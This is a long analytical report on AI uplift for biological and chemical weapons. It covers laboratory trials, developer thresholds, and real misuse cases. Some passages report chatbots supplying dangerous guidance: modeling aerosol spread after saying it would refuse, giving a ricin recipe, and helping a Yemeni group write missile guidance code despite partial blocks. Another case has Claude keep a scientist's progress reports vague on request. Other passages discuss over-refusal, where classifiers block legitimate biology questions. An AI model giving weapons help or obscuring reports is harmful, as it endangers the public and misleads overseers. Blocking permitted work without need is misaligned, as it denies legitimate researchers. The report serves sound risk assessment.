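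The popularity of biology degrees is fairly weak evidence about what a lone attacker could do. Students have teachers who notice their mistakes, and members of competition teams have supervisors and teammates. Active Site's participants had no such help, so their results are better evidence, and they partly support each side. More than half of the internet group succeeded at cell culture without a teacher or a chatbot, although it requires sterile technique and the ability to tell whether cells are healthy. Hong and colleagues say this challenges the assumption that people can learn such work only from a mentor. But fewer than one in five people in either group managed cloning or virus production, even though they were given a laboratory, equipment and materials.

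The recount helps to explain the failures in cloning. Choosing a design is closer to expert judgment than to manual skill, but it is judgment that someone could write down, so a better model can supply it. If most of the remaining barrier is of this kind, it will weaken as models improve. Chatbots will do less to lower the barrier if it consists mainly of manual skill and noticing that something looks wrong, though video and practice may still help. The evidence so far suggests that both kinds of barrier matter, in proportions that probably vary by task.

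The two sides also disagree about which skills a dangerous project would need. The trial cannot settle that, because Active Site used harmless substitutes, simplified some of the work and never asked anyone to combine the steps into a complete project. It also provided the laboratory, which an attacker would have to find or build. But a determined attacker could spend far longer learning than the trial's eight weeks. SecureBio's point about basic skills is a persuasive warning against relying on inexperience alone as a safeguard, but it does not show that most beginners could complete a long project by themselves.

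### Evidence since the trial

No comparable laboratory trial with 2026 models seems to have appeared by early December 2026. UK AISI has studied how using a model affects success in laboratory work. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds* reports that it found novices can succeed at hard laboratory tasks when they have a chatbot. UK AISI says it aims to release more of these results. This finding alone does not establish uplift, since some novices also succeed without a chatbot. In Active Site's internet group, 42 of the 76 people succeeded at cell culture.

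UK AISI found that non-experts with a chatbot had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible plan for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). This is again a ratio of odds, not of probabilities, as Transformer's description of it as "almost five times more likely" implies. If, hypothetically, 20% of the internet group had succeeded, 4.7 times the odds would mean 54% with a chatbot, or 2.7 times the share. The institute had some plans tested in a laboratory to check its scoring, but the figure measures how well people wrote plans, and Active Site's results show how much can go wrong in the laboratory work that follows.

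Developers are also testing models on tasks closer to daily laboratory work. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*, published in November 2026, introduces 100 routine tasks in which a model has to interpret raw experimental data, including ambiguous images and conflicting observations. Such tests could show whether a model can recognise a failed experiment, which is where a beginner most needs help. They don't show whether a beginner would supply the right image or act correctly on the answer.

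Automation might reduce the need for practical skill. *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents* (Turner, 2026) discusses AutoDNA, a laboratory in Shanghai where AI agents turn requests in ordinary language into experiments and run the equipment. The person making the request needs much less skill than someone working by hand. But people built the laboratory, prepared its supplies and stepped in when equipment failed, and the demonstrations did not involve living cells. Turner points out that the AutoDNA work does not show that novices could do anything dangerous with such a system.

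New trials are slow to arrive mainly because they take so much work. Righetti, who helped run the Active Site trial, writes in a post for the research organisation METR (2026) that it cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year. Four new frontier models came out during the trial. He recommends running such trials about every six months, alongside the quicker written tests that developers can repeat for each release. He says skilled staff are harder to find than money. Active Site intends to repeat its study. The forecasters who had seen its first results expected 7% of novices with chatbots to complete the core tasks in a 2026 repeat, rising to 11% by 2030. However, they predicted this before the recount showed how many of the failures had begun with a bad design.

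## What do developers find when they test their own models?

Before each release, developers run tests that are much quicker than Active Site's laboratory trial. They compare the results with a capability threshold, a level of ability defined in advance at which stronger safeguards apply.

### Where the thresholds are

In 2025, Anthropic required protections called ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3) for models that could "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" to obtain and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Its example of such a background was an undergraduate science degree. The protections include classifiers and tighter security against theft of the model. A higher threshold, ASL-4, applied to models that could substantially help state programmes with moderate resources.

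OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) rates a model "High" if it could give novices meaningful help in creating known biological or chemical threats. It counts anyone with a basic relevant technical background as a novice. The next rating, "Critical", covers models that could enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat. Google DeepMind's first threshold in 2025 was similar to the other two companies'. A model reached it if it could help someone with few resources enough to substantially increase their ability to cause mass casualties.

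None of the three companies' definitions specifies how much help is "significant" or "meaningful", so each decision involves a good deal of judgment. Two of the companies do measure uplift against a fixed baseline, which is the tools of 2023 for Anthropic and those of 2021 for OpenAI. A fixed baseline guards against overlooking many small increases that add up to a large one.

### How "cannot rule it out" became the standard

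Anthropic's policy required the stronger protections unless the company had determined that a model was far enough below the threshold, according to *Activating ASL3 protections*. To avoid them, the company therefore had to show that a model was too weak to be dangerous. Written tests suit this purpose because low scores on them are more informative than high ones. Showing that a model has crossed the threshold usually takes a trial with people.

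Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, was the first model that Anthropic could not clear in this way. The evidence in its system card, the report that a developer publishes with a new model, was mixed. Opus 4 beat experts on 17 of 33 questions about biological weapons, below Anthropic's threshold of 27 and one fewer than the previous model. Opus 4 scored 0.83 and 0.72 on two long virology tasks. A score below 0.5 would have been reassuring, and one above 0.8 alarming. Biosecurity specialists from the consultancy Deloitte questioned the model over three days and found substantially increased risk in some parts of the process, but also errors that would have stopped many attackers.

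Anthropic released Opus 4 with ASL-3 protections but said it had not determined whether the model needed them. It applied them partly to test and refine them before they became necessary.

OpenAI made a similar decision in July 2025, when it treated ChatGPT agent, a version of its chatbot that can carry out tasks on a computer, as "High" in biology. It described the rating as a precaution and said it had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. In August, Google DeepMind reported that Gemini 2.5 Deep Think had reached an early-warning level set below the company's own threshold.

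Developers sensibly applied these ratings as a precaution, so the ratings are weak evidence of uplift. In 2025, neither "ASL-3" nor "High" meant that a developer had shown its model could help a novice build a weapon. *Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels* argues that developers now make many of their decisions under this uncertainty, and proposes warning levels based on which bottlenecks a model removes. With such levels, outsiders would at least know more about what a company had found.

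### The novice planning trial

The most direct evidence on Opus 4 came from a trial in which novices planned how to acquire a biological weapon. Anthropic gave groups of eight to ten people up to two days to write a complete plan. One group had only basic internet resources, while others also had a Claude model with its safeguards removed. Deloitte graded the plans against a detailed rubric.

The internet-only group averaged 25%, people with the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 42%, and people with Opus 4 averaged 63%. Every participant's plan contained critical failures. Anthropic put the uplift from Opus 4 at 2.53 times. Its threat analysis had suggested that uplift of up to 2.8 times would keep the risk acceptable and that uplift of five times or more would create significant additional risk. The result was below 2.8, but Anthropic judged it too close to rule out the need for ASL-3.

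Anthropic was right not to rely on the gap between 2.53 and 2.8. The 25% and the 63% each had a margin of 13 points either way. At the extremes of those margins, the ratio could be as low as 1.3 (50 ÷ 38) or as high as 6.3 (76 ÷ 12). With the comparison group at 25%, the result also could not have reached the upper line, because even perfect plans from everyone using Claude would have given an uplift of only four times.

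The trial was small, but there were few others like it. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) credited only one of seven developers, Anthropic, with such a trial, although OpenAI had run its larger one with GPT-4 in 2024. Developers relied heavily on cheaper written tests. In June 2025, Epoch AI found that benchmarks made up about 40% of Anthropic's biological risk tests, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's.

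### Trials with trained biologists

For its later trials, Anthropic recruited biologists with doctorates but no background in biological weapons or defence. They had 16 hours to write a complete protocol for producing a virus in a laboratory. Graders scored the protocols on a 96-point rubric and checked for 18 critical failures, any one of which would ruin the procedure.

In the trial of Claude Opus 4.5, ten people had the model and eleven had only the internet. The group with the model scored 1.97 times as high as the internet-only group. Anthropic then repeated the exercise for Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable model that it tested in spring 2026 and withheld from general release. The twelve people who used Mythos Preview had a reported average score of 64% of the available marks, and the six who had only the internet averaged 37%, a ratio of about 1.7. Anthropic also reports the average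 number of critical failures for each model.

| Who wrote the protocol | People or runs | Average critical failures (out of 18) |
|---|---|---|
| Biologists with Opus 4.5 (earlier trial) | 10 | 5.6 |
| Biologists with Opus 4.6 | 10 | 6.6 |
| Biologists with Mythos Preview | 12 | 4.3 |
| Mythos Preview working alone | 5 | 4.0 |

Anthropic would have considered an average below 1.8 notable. Nobody produced a complete protocol, and the best one written with Mythos Preview still had two critical errors. Anthropic describes the improvement over the internet-only group as significant, so the models did help trained people on this task. The exact ratios mean little, however. Mythos Preview had a lower ratio than the older Opus 4.5 even though its users made fewer critical errors. The comparison group had only six people, so one or two strong biologists could account for that. People using Opus 4.6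 also made more critical errors than people using its predecessor, but they had three days to complete their 16 hours, while the earlier group had four.

Mythos Preview did about as well alone as with a biologist. Similarly, the best models working alone had outscored the novices using them in the written tests by Zhang and colleagues. A doctorate may therefore add little to what the model can already do on written tasks, though it probably matters more in the laboratory.

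In a separate trial, ten biologists used Mythos Preview to plan a catastrophic biological attack. Anthropic doesn't describe a comparison group that used only the internet, so this trial alone can't show uplift. Outside graders found no plan that was both highly uplifted and likely to succeed, and they rated the results as similar to those from earlier models. They also noticed that the model would develop a participant's unworkable idea without questioning it. That weakness would hinder beginners most, since they are the most likely to start from a bad idea.

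### From doubt to a finding

In February 2026, Anthropic stopped using safety levels as thresholds and defined two new thresholds, CB-1 and CB-2. A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds make and use known chemical or biological weapons capable of catastrophic damage. It reaches CB-2 if it can significantly help more capable groups, such as teams with expert backing, make new weapons that could do far more damage than COVID-19.

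The company's first assessment under the new policy, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), rated the risk from known weapons as "very low but not negligible", counting the effect of safeguards. Anthropic admitted "significant uncertainty" about how much good test results would translate into help for a real attacker over several months. The best model at the time was Opus 4.6, but Anthropic reused the novice planning result from Opus 4. It reserves these expensive trials for weaker models whose level of protection is still undecided. This is a reasonable way to choose safeguards, since the strongest models get the stricter ones anyway, but it leaves the public without a novice trial of the models likely to help the most.

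In the Mythos Preview system card, Anthropic found it hard to be confident whether the model had reached CB-1, meaning that it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background to make a known weapon. By September it had taken a firmer position, judging "with some uncertainty" in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 that this model has CB-1 capabilities. The finding is about the underlying model. Fable 5.1, the version for general use, has additional safeguards that block high-risk requests in biology, while vetted organisations can use Mythos 5.1. Anthropic kept this arrangement for the 5.2 models in November, according to *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

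In about sixteen months, Anthropic went from being unable to rule out that its model could provide meaningful help to concluding that it could. This is important evidence, partly because the conclusion brings Anthropic costs and restrictions. It is still an expert judgment about capability, and no published laboratory trial has shown a novice getting that far with a 2026 model.

Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.1 falls short of CB-2, but it had already changed the definition. The old wording was "significant help", and Anthropic had conceded in the Mythos Preview card that, on a very literal reading, many models already gave capable groups such help simply by making them more productive. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the August 2026 risk report replaced this wording with the ability to "functionally substitute" for scarce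 human expertise. Mowshowitz objects in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the new definition ignores other ways a model could help.

Anthropic has a point that a threshold would be useless if any good research tool crossed it. But the company rewrote the definition after its models had arguably met the old one. Such changes would be easier to trust if someone outside the company approved them.

### Do trained people matter more than novices?

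Most of these thresholds start with people who have little training, and some biosecurity researchers think this is a mistake. They argue that trained people will benefit first, because they know what to ask and can spot a bad answer. By the time novices succeed in a trial, experts could have had the same help for a year or more. The Aum Shinrikyo and anthrax letter cases also fit this view, since neither seems to have been the work of novices.

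Novices, however, far outnumber specialists. Suppose that one person in a million would try to kill on a huge scale if they could. That would be 300 of 300 million Americans, but only 0.2 of the roughly 200,000 with doctorates in biology. If 40% of the specialists could make a virus with an AI's help, as Righetti estimates for his future scenario, they would contribute 0.08 capable attackers on average. The 300 novices would contribute as many if each had a 1 in 3,750 chance of being able to do the same.

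The calculation assumes that specialists are no more likely than anyone else to want to do harm, but nobody knows whether that is true, and one determined specialist would invalidate it. Still, it shows why even a very low success rate among novices could matter, and why a trial of 153 people could easily fail to detect it.

The two arguments are compatible if trials of experts serve as an early warning and the number of novices determines how large the danger might become. Both also apply to people in between, who have a biology degree and are skilled in using AI. These people are much more numerous than specialists and much more capable than complete beginners. Anthropic's phrase "basic technical backgrounds" roughly describes the lower end of this group.

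The developers' tests don't settle whether novices or trained biologists gain more. Novices had an uplift of 2.53 times in the planning trial and biologists had an uplift of 1.7 to 2 times in the protocol trials, but the tasks and scoring were different. More than a dozen specialists assessed Mythos Preview for Anthropic. Their median rating was 2 out of 4, which means the model gives specific information that saves an expert meaningful time, and none gave it the top mark. Several concluded that the model helps users most in the areas they know least about, but one cautioned that people may not notice errors outside their own field. No published trial seems to have measured how much chatbots help trained biologists with laboratory work.

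### How much can outsiders check?

A developer that tests its own model chooses the tasks, sets the pass mark and decides what to publish, all while wanting to release the product. Honest assessors can also overlook things. The Next Web reports that in August 2026 Anthropic raised its February estimate of its models' risk from very low to low. Anthropic had not originally considered the platforms where contractors rated the models' answers, on which the classifiers had been switched off. Anthropic deserves credit for publishing the correction, but readers in February could not have known that the estimate was incomplete.

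Outside reviewers have found weaknesses in Anthropic's risk assessments even where they accepted the conclusion. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* agrees that the model probably falls short of CB-2. But it criticises Anthropic for relying on what may have been fewer than ten experts, only three of them for chemical weapons, and for not asking third parties to assess these risks before release. It also suggests that one biological design test understated the model's ability, because the human participants had an estimated two to ten times the model's resources. On a different risk, METR (2026), which had access to some unpublished material, found that Anthropic's report did not adequately support its argument that the risk from automated research was very low.

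Other critics think that developers are too easily reassured. Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, argue that assessments may create a false sense of security when they treat the need for tacit knowledge as a barrier. One of their examples is a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to make an explosive. His case shows what a determined individual can do, but chemistry may be a poor guide to biology, as suggested by Aum Shinrikyo's very different results with chemical and biological weapons.

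Government testers have no product to sell, and work by one of them, UK AISI, supports the developers' results on written tasks. The institute found that chatbots greatly improved non-experts' written plans, and it reported in 2025 that models had overtaken specialists with doctorates at troubleshooting laboratory work. It too depends on developers for early access to models.

The United States keeps much of its testing secret. The National Nuclear Security Administration, which looks after the country's nuclear weapons, has tested Anthropic's models for nuclear and radiological risks since February 2024. It shares only high-level results and guidance with the company, and Anthropic does not publish them. The secrecy is easy to justify, since a detailed result could itself help an attacker, but it means the public has to trust the testers. The American and British institutes have published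 some joint results on biology, including tests of an updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before their release in 2024, but those models are now far out of date.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* has the broadest range of independent authors, but it reviews existing evidence rather than testing models itself. It says developers could not rule out meaningful help to novices, but this is based on the same company tests, so it is not a separate confirmation. The report also warns that pre-release test results do not reliably predict how useful or risky a model will be in the real world.

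## What have real users asked for, and what did they get?

Records of real conversations could show who asks chatbots for dangerous help and what they do with it, which tests before release cannot. Developers hold almost all of these records, but in 2026 the public learned something about them from scientists who shared their own conversations, insiders who spoke to a newspaper, and Anthropic, which published some cases.

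### What experts drew out of the chatbots

In April, The New York Times' *AI bots told scientists how to make biological weapons* (2026) described more than a dozen conversations between scientists and chatbots. An AI company had hired one of the scientists, Stanford microbiologist David Relman, in 2025 to test a product before release. He said the chatbot explained how to make a notorious pathogen resist treatment, then suggested how and where to release it. "It was answering questions that I hadn't thought to ask it," he said. A confidentiality agreement prevents him from naming the product. The company added some safeguards after his test, but he thought they were insufficient.

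Kevin Esvelt, a genetic engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who has consulted for Anthropic and OpenAI, shared several more conversations. ChatGPT told him it would not help model how biological material spreads through the air, then modeled how pollen would spread over a large city. Gemini ranked animal diseases by the damage they could do to farming. Claude gave him a recipe for a new toxin against rodents, which he thought a biologist could easily adapt for use on people. Another scientist, who stayed anonymous, got 8,000 words from Google's Deep Research tool on making a virus that had once caused a pandemic. He found mistakes but believed the answer could still significantly help someone with bad intentions.

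All three companies replied that the conversations lacked the detail a person would need to cause harm. Google added that its own biologists had reviewed Esvelt's conversations with Gemini and judged the information public and harmless. Alexandra Sanderford, a safety leader at Anthropic, said there was an enormous difference between plausible-sounding text and what someone would need to act. But Google also said its newest models would refuse the "more serious" requests, including the one for the virus, so it evidently did not regard everything in the transcripts as ordinary reference material.

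Outside experts were more worried about skilled users than about beginners. Jens Kuhn, a bioweapons expert, thought the logistical advice could help trained biologists refine a plan, because experienced people often find it harder to turn a virus into a weapon than to make the virus. Gustavo Palacios, a virologist at Mount Sinai in New York, was also concerned about experienced users. He doubted that an amateur could manage the laboratory work, which he compared to taking apart a Swiss watch and putting it back together.

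These transcripts are good evidence of what chatbots will tell people who know what to ask, but weak evidence of uplift. Nobody checked what the same scientists could have found with a search engine, and a novice might not have thought of their questions or noticed the errors. The newspaper sensibly withheld the most dangerous details, so readers must rely on the experts' judgment of how accurate the answers were.

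### Hundreds of requests to ChatGPT

*Report Says 'Hundreds' of Users Asked ChatGPT About Bioweapons and Poisons* (Pearl, 2026) relays a Wall Street Journal investigation from July. Current and former employees of AI companies, including OpenAI, as well as policy advisers and weapons researchers, said that hundreds of people around the world had asked ChatGPT how to make poisons and biological weapons. These users do not appear to have been testers. OpenAI said most of the requests were about poisons.

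Some of these people got detailed instructions written at a secondary school level. According to the Journal's sources, specialists in biology and terrorism later reviewed the exchanges and judged some of them "deadly accurate". Digi.no's *KI-chatboter blir lurt til å gi oppskrifter på biologiske våpen* (2026) describes a user who asked how to make ricin, a lethal plant toxin, received thorough guidance, and only then expressed a wish to kill their parents. If that order is right, the user had not stated this motive when the chatbot answered, but the request was dangerous whatever the motive.

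OpenAI banned the users and did not tell the authorities. It told the Journal that it refers such requests to law enforcement when it considers the danger credible and real. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* describes the test as "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others". Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026) reports that OpenAI had also banned the person who later carried out the Tumbler Ridge shooting in Canada, without alerting police. No US law directly required OpenAI to report the weapons requests, according to Digi.no.

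Hundreds of people are a small share of ChatGPT's users. It had about 700 million weekly users in August 2025, so 700 people would be one in a million. But the count covers only people whose requests came to light, and someone serious about an attack would have more reason to hide why they were asking. Others were presumably curious, writing fiction or testing the limits. The accounts of the investigation don't mention anyone who went on to make or use a weapon, but without knowing what became of these people, we can't tell how many were dangerous.

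When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it treated the model's reasoning version as "High" in biology, again as a precaution. According to The Decoder's *Hundreds asked ChatGPT for poison and bioweapon recipes*, the Journal also reported that OpenAI lowered the rating that autumn, although employees had kept finding problematic answers after the release. Executives had reportedly told staff that the models should not refuse too often, because refusals could hinder health researchers.

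Public accounts do not establish whether OpenAI lowered the rating mainly because better tests showed that the model was less capable than it had feared, or mainly to reduce refusals. Better test results could reasonably justify withdrawing a precaution, but a wish to reduce refusals would be much harder to defend, since the rating was supposed to describe what the model could do. In either case, the accurate answers show that some dangerous requests got past the safeguards of a model that OpenAI itself had chosen to treat as high-risk.

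### Working scientists on Claude

In September, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) described five cases in which scientists had used Claude for research that could support biological weapons. Anthropic believes no private company had previously published such evidence about its own platform. It withheld the countries, the institutions and most of the scientific detail. It says of the scientists, "We do not assert that they intended harm."

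The five cases differ a good deal in how much help Claude gave:

| Research | What Claude did |
|---|---|
| Making a mosquito-borne virus more harmful, at a military institute | Classifiers blocked the original request for help with a grant application. Claude later gave editorial help with related work |
| How bird flu adapts to mammals | Weaker models helped with data analysis, study design and writing over several weeks |
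| How pox viruses evade the immune system | Claude Opus 5 drafted a complete grant application in about an hour |
| A catalogue of animal venoms, with new molecules based on them | Claude helped to build the catalogue and the design software |
| Redesigning toxins on a computer, for a national programme | Claude helped with the research and with progress reports, which the scientist asked it to keep vague |

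The users reached Claude from regions where Anthropic does not offer it, or through resellers that hid the users' identities. This makes the cases more suspicious, but scientists in those regions would have to evade the restrictions for innocent work too. The stated aim of the venom research was to develop painkillers and other medicines, and the pox virus proposal was to study how to weaken the virus. The mosquito-borne virus is the most worrying case, because a military institute was to do the work and the experiments would have selected for a more harmful virus. Even in that case, Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, said the company did not know whether anyone meant to turn the research into a weapon.

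Some reactions went further than the evidence. Volz's New York Times article, *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*, calls the cases "several potential plots". Andrew Weber, a former US assistant secretary of defense who reviewed the findings before publication, described the users as "state-sponsored biological weapons developers". Anthropic's more cautious wording fits the published facts better. The company examined 30 days of activity linked to institutions of adversarial states and found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. Anthropic had reason to watch this group, so the share of worrying work is probably much lower among biologists in general.

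Anthropic can see the conversations, which outsiders cannot. It also has an interest in the conclusion, since it already restricts access from these regions and argues for offering the most capable biology models only to vetted users. The cases do support the narrower claim that trained people at well-equipped institutions will go to some trouble to use these models, and that the models save them time.

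How much difference that help made is less clear. Anthropic defines uplift here as how much more harm someone caused with AI than without it, which is narrower than the usual meaning. Nobody has linked any harm to the biological cases, so there is nothing to measure under this definition. Anthropic judged the uplift for the bird flu research to be limited and mostly clerical. The pox virus grant application is a clearer example of AI saving time, because a scientist would normally need far longer than an hour to write one. But the application was only a proposal, and the laboratory already had the staff and facilities to do the work.

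### Does it matter that the facts are public?

Developers often reply that their chatbot only repeated information anyone could find. Google said this about Esvelt's conversations, and OpenAI has said it about real plots. If that is true, the chatbot gave the user no uplift.

For a single fact, the reply is usually convincing, since the chatbot saves only a little time. It is less convincing when a task needs many facts, because a person has to find every one of them and recognise which versions are right. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a plan depends on six public facts. A novice with a search engine has a 60% chance of getting each one right, and a novice with a chatbot has a 90% chance. If the chances are independent, the probability of getting all six is:

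search engine: 0.6⁶ ≈ 5%

chatbot: 0.9⁶ ≈ 53%

The novice is now about eleven times as likely to have a sound plan, even though the chatbot has revealed nothing secret. If the chatbot were right only 60% of the time, the novice would lose that advantage.

To test whether chatbots add anything to public information, some trials compare people who have a chatbot with people who have only the internet. Zhang and colleagues and UK AISI both found that the chatbot groups did better on written work. The internet-only groups had access to nearly everything public, including the facts they needed, but many people could not find those facts or put them together.

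In a 2023 exercise, students questioned chatbots about pandemics and had a list of possible pandemic pathogens within an hour, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. The exercise had no comparison group using only the internet, so a search engine might have worked just as well.

Having a chatbot gather information helps less when a person already has the right source, as Zhang and colleagues' long virology problem suggested. A trained scientist who knows the literature may therefore gain little from it.

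Correcting mistakes is a different kind of help. A published method may be accurate and still fail for a particular person, who then needs to know what went wrong. SecureBio's virology test consists of problems like this, and leading models now outscore the experts on it. The knowledge needed to diagnose one person's failed experiment may be scattered across hundreds of public papers, but the diagnosis itself hasn't been published, so it makes little sense to call it "already public".

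The same is true of advice tailored to someone's equipment, location or plan. Relman was alarmed partly because the chatbot raised possibilities he had not considered. No published trial seems to have isolated the effect of tailoring. Tailoring probably matters most for people with enough training to recognise a good suggestion, who are also the people Kuhn and Palacios worry about.

The test should therefore be whether the same person, with the same time and a search engine, would have reached an equally usable answer, not whether the facts were public. By that test, the evidence supports the claim that chatbots help with written planning and troubleshooting. The companies' stronger defence is that text alone is not enough to act on, and the Active Site trial gives this some support. But that defence will weaken if newer models stop giving the bad advice that held back some of the trial's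 novices.

### Bombs, toxins and a failed rocket

Police have found chatbot conversations while investigating several attacks. On 1 January 2025, Matthew Livelsberger, a US Army special forces soldier, blew up a Tesla Cybertruck outside the Trump hotel in Las Vegas. He shot himself just before the explosion, which left seven other people with minor injuries. Las Vegas police said he had asked ChatGPT about explosives and related purchases. OpenAI said ChatGPT gave him publicly available information and warned him against harmful or illegal activity.

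The chatbot probably did not change the outcome, though it may have saved Livelsberger some time. A search engine could have answered most of the questions that police made public, and he had years of military experience. It is fair to reply that the information was already public in this case, but that reply would have been less fair if the chatbot had corrected a faulty design.

A more destructive attack, the May 2025 bombing of a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California, killed the bomber, Guy Edward Bartkus, and injured four other people. Federal investigators said he had used an AI chat program to research how to make powerful explosions. They accused another man, Daniel Park, of supplying a large quantity of chemicals and experimenting with Bartkus at his home. Park died in custody the following month, so no trial tested the allegations.

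The chatbot may have improved the Palm Springs bomb, but the public evidence does not show that it did. Investigators described what Bartkus asked, but his questions are little evidence of whether he followed the answers or whether they were better than what he already knew. If the allegations against Park are true, Bartkus also had a human collaborator and a supply of materials, and either could have mattered more than the chatbot's advice.

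In 2025, police in the Indian state of Gujarat arrested a 35-year-old doctor and accused him of trying to produce the toxin ricin for an attack on behalf of the Islamic State group. A lead investigator told The New York Times that the doctor had sought advice from ChatGPT and from Google's AI-powered search. OpenAI said that, judging by public reports, he had looked for information that was already online. Google said it did not know enough to comment.

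The arrest came before any attack, so the chatbots did not change the final outcome. They may have advanced the doctor's preparations, but that depends on what he already knew and which answers he used, and neither is public. He was a trained physician, so the case shows little about what a novice could do. Alexe (2026), in *From Lab Expertise to Chat Interface*, raises the concern that chatbots may make toxin attacks easier, as well as attacks with pathogens. Toxins deserve separate attention because they don't spread from person to person, so an attack with one could kill but could not start an epidemic.

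In Nigeria, members of the jihadist group Boko Haram reportedly asked a chatbot how to modify motorcycles for jumping, then used them in a successful attack. Of these cases, this is the one where a chatbot's advice is most likely to have contributed to a successful attack. The attackers also practised a great deal, and Pearl argues that a decent book on off-road riding would probably have helped them just as much. It is hard to say how much the chatbot added without knowing whether they had such a book or would have looked for one.

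The most extensive technical help went to a group in northern Yemen that was developing missiles. Anthropic found that the group had used Claude in place of human software engineers to write guidance software. Safeguards blocked many of the group's requests, but not all. The group then test-fired a guided rocket, apparently without success, and returned to Claude within hours to find out why. Anthropic has no evidence that the group fielded a working weapon.

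In other violent cases, including the shooting at Florida State University, the main allegations have been about advice or encouragement more than technical help with a weapon.

As of early December 2026, no biological attack appears to have been publicly traced to help from a chatbot. This is only somewhat reassuring, because such attacks were already rare. The New York Times counts a few dozen since 1970, most of them fairly small. If the total is 36, the average is about two every three years. Even if chatbots doubled that rate, they would add only about two attacks in three years, which would be hard to distinguish from chance.

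Tracing an attack to a chatbot also requires a record of the conversation. Once police identify a suspect, they can search the suspect's devices or ask the developer for the record, but it may no longer exist. If the suspect ran an open-weight model on their own computer, the developer won't have a record.

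## How well can developers withhold dangerous knowledge?

A developer can leave hazardous text out of a model's training data and teach the model to refuse dangerous requests. It can also screen requests and answers with classifiers, ban suspicious accounts, and reserve its strongest biology models for people whose identity and work it has checked. All of these measures hinder some legitimate work.

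### Leaving hazardous text out of training

Language models learn from hundreds of millions of documents or more, far too many for people to read. For *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) therefore built an automatic filter with two stages. The first stage searched each document for words from a list of biological terms and flagged the roughly 8% of documents that contained enough of them. In the second stage, a small language model classified each flagged document as one to keep or remove. A stricter version skipped the second stage and removed everything flagged. The filtering needed less than 1% of the computing power used for training.

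The researchers then trained models of 6.9 billion parameters, small by current standards, with and without the filter. The filtered models knew much less about a set of harmless topics related to biological weapons, but did no worse on unrelated subjects. They also resisted attempts to restore the knowledge by further training on up to 300 million tokens (fragments of words) of relevant text. That was more than ten times what models protected by other methods could withstand.

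Still, 300 million tokens is only about 0.05% of the 550 billion used in the original training, so a well-funded attacker could go much further than the test did. Anthropic removed some hazardous material from its own training data, but considers it plausible that a sophisticated attacker with the model's parameters could undo the removal. O'Brien and colleagues also found that a filtered model can still use the information when it comes from elsewhere, such as a search tool, so filtering offers little protection in that case.

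Nobody knows how well these results carry over to frontier models. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) cites one encouraging experiment in which filtering reduced the unwanted knowledge more in larger models, but the largest had only 1.8 billion parameters. Filtering is already the usual safeguard for models that work with genetic or protein sequences rather than ordinary language. The developers of one such model, Evo 2, trained it without the genomes of viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms.

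Legitimate virologists lose out because they, like everyone else, get a model without the dangerous knowledge. Some other techniques can produce two versions of a model, one with that knowledge for trusted users and one without it.

### Teaching a model to refuse

Developers also train models to decline dangerous requests. This is probably enough to stop someone who asks plainly and gives up at the first refusal. In February 2026, Anthropic still relied mainly on refusal training and its usage rules for weaker models such as Claude Sonnet 4, which it thought could do little harm even if someone bypassed these safeguards.

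Refusal training changes how a model responds but leaves most of its knowledge in place. Outside testers still get prohibited answers from some models, and Anthropic expects that attackers could get them relatively easily if refusal were the only protection.

A model that refuses too readily is also less useful to students, doctors and researchers, an objection OpenAI's executives reportedly raised. The model usually has only the conversation to judge a user's intent by, and a nurse and a poisoner may ask the same question about a toxic dose.

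### Classifiers and false alarms

A classifier is separate from the model, so it can block an answer that the model would otherwise give. Anthropic writes rules for what to allow and block, produces training examples from them, and trains the classifier on those examples.

Even a very accurate classifier will block mostly innocent people if dangerous requests are rare. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one request in a million is dangerous, and that the classifier catches every dangerous request but also blocks 0.1% of innocent ones. Out of a million requests, it would block:

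dangerous: 1 × 100% = 1

innocent: 999,999 × 0.1% ≈ 1,000

The classifier judges 99.9% of requests correctly, but only about one in a thousand of the requests it blocks is dangerous. At five minutes each, a person would need about 83 hours to review a thousand blocked requests and find the dangerous one. Cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.01% would still leave about a hundred innocent requests blocked for each dangerous one.

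The harm from false alarms depends on what happens after a block. Giving a thousand people a slightly worse answer does little harm, but wrongly closing their accounts or sending police to their homes would be a serious injustice. False alarms also affect some users more than others, since most people never ask about viruses but a virologist might trigger the classifier every day.

Claude Fable 5, an earlier version of Anthropic's strongest model for general use, shows how many harmless questions a safeguard can block. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the company launched it with a classifier that blocked almost all biology questions and sent them to Opus 5, which is less capable in biology. Anthropic knew this would frustrate legitimate users but preferred it to delaying the whole model by weeks or months. In August, it rewrote the rules with advice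 from outside experts and retrained the classifier, which cut the number of biology requests sent to Opus 5 by about 85% in its tests. Anthropic had therefore come to judge most of what the first classifier blocked safe enough to answer. The new version allows more questions about symptoms, laboratory results and schoolwork, but still blocks virology, toxicology and molecular design, so professional biologists gained little.

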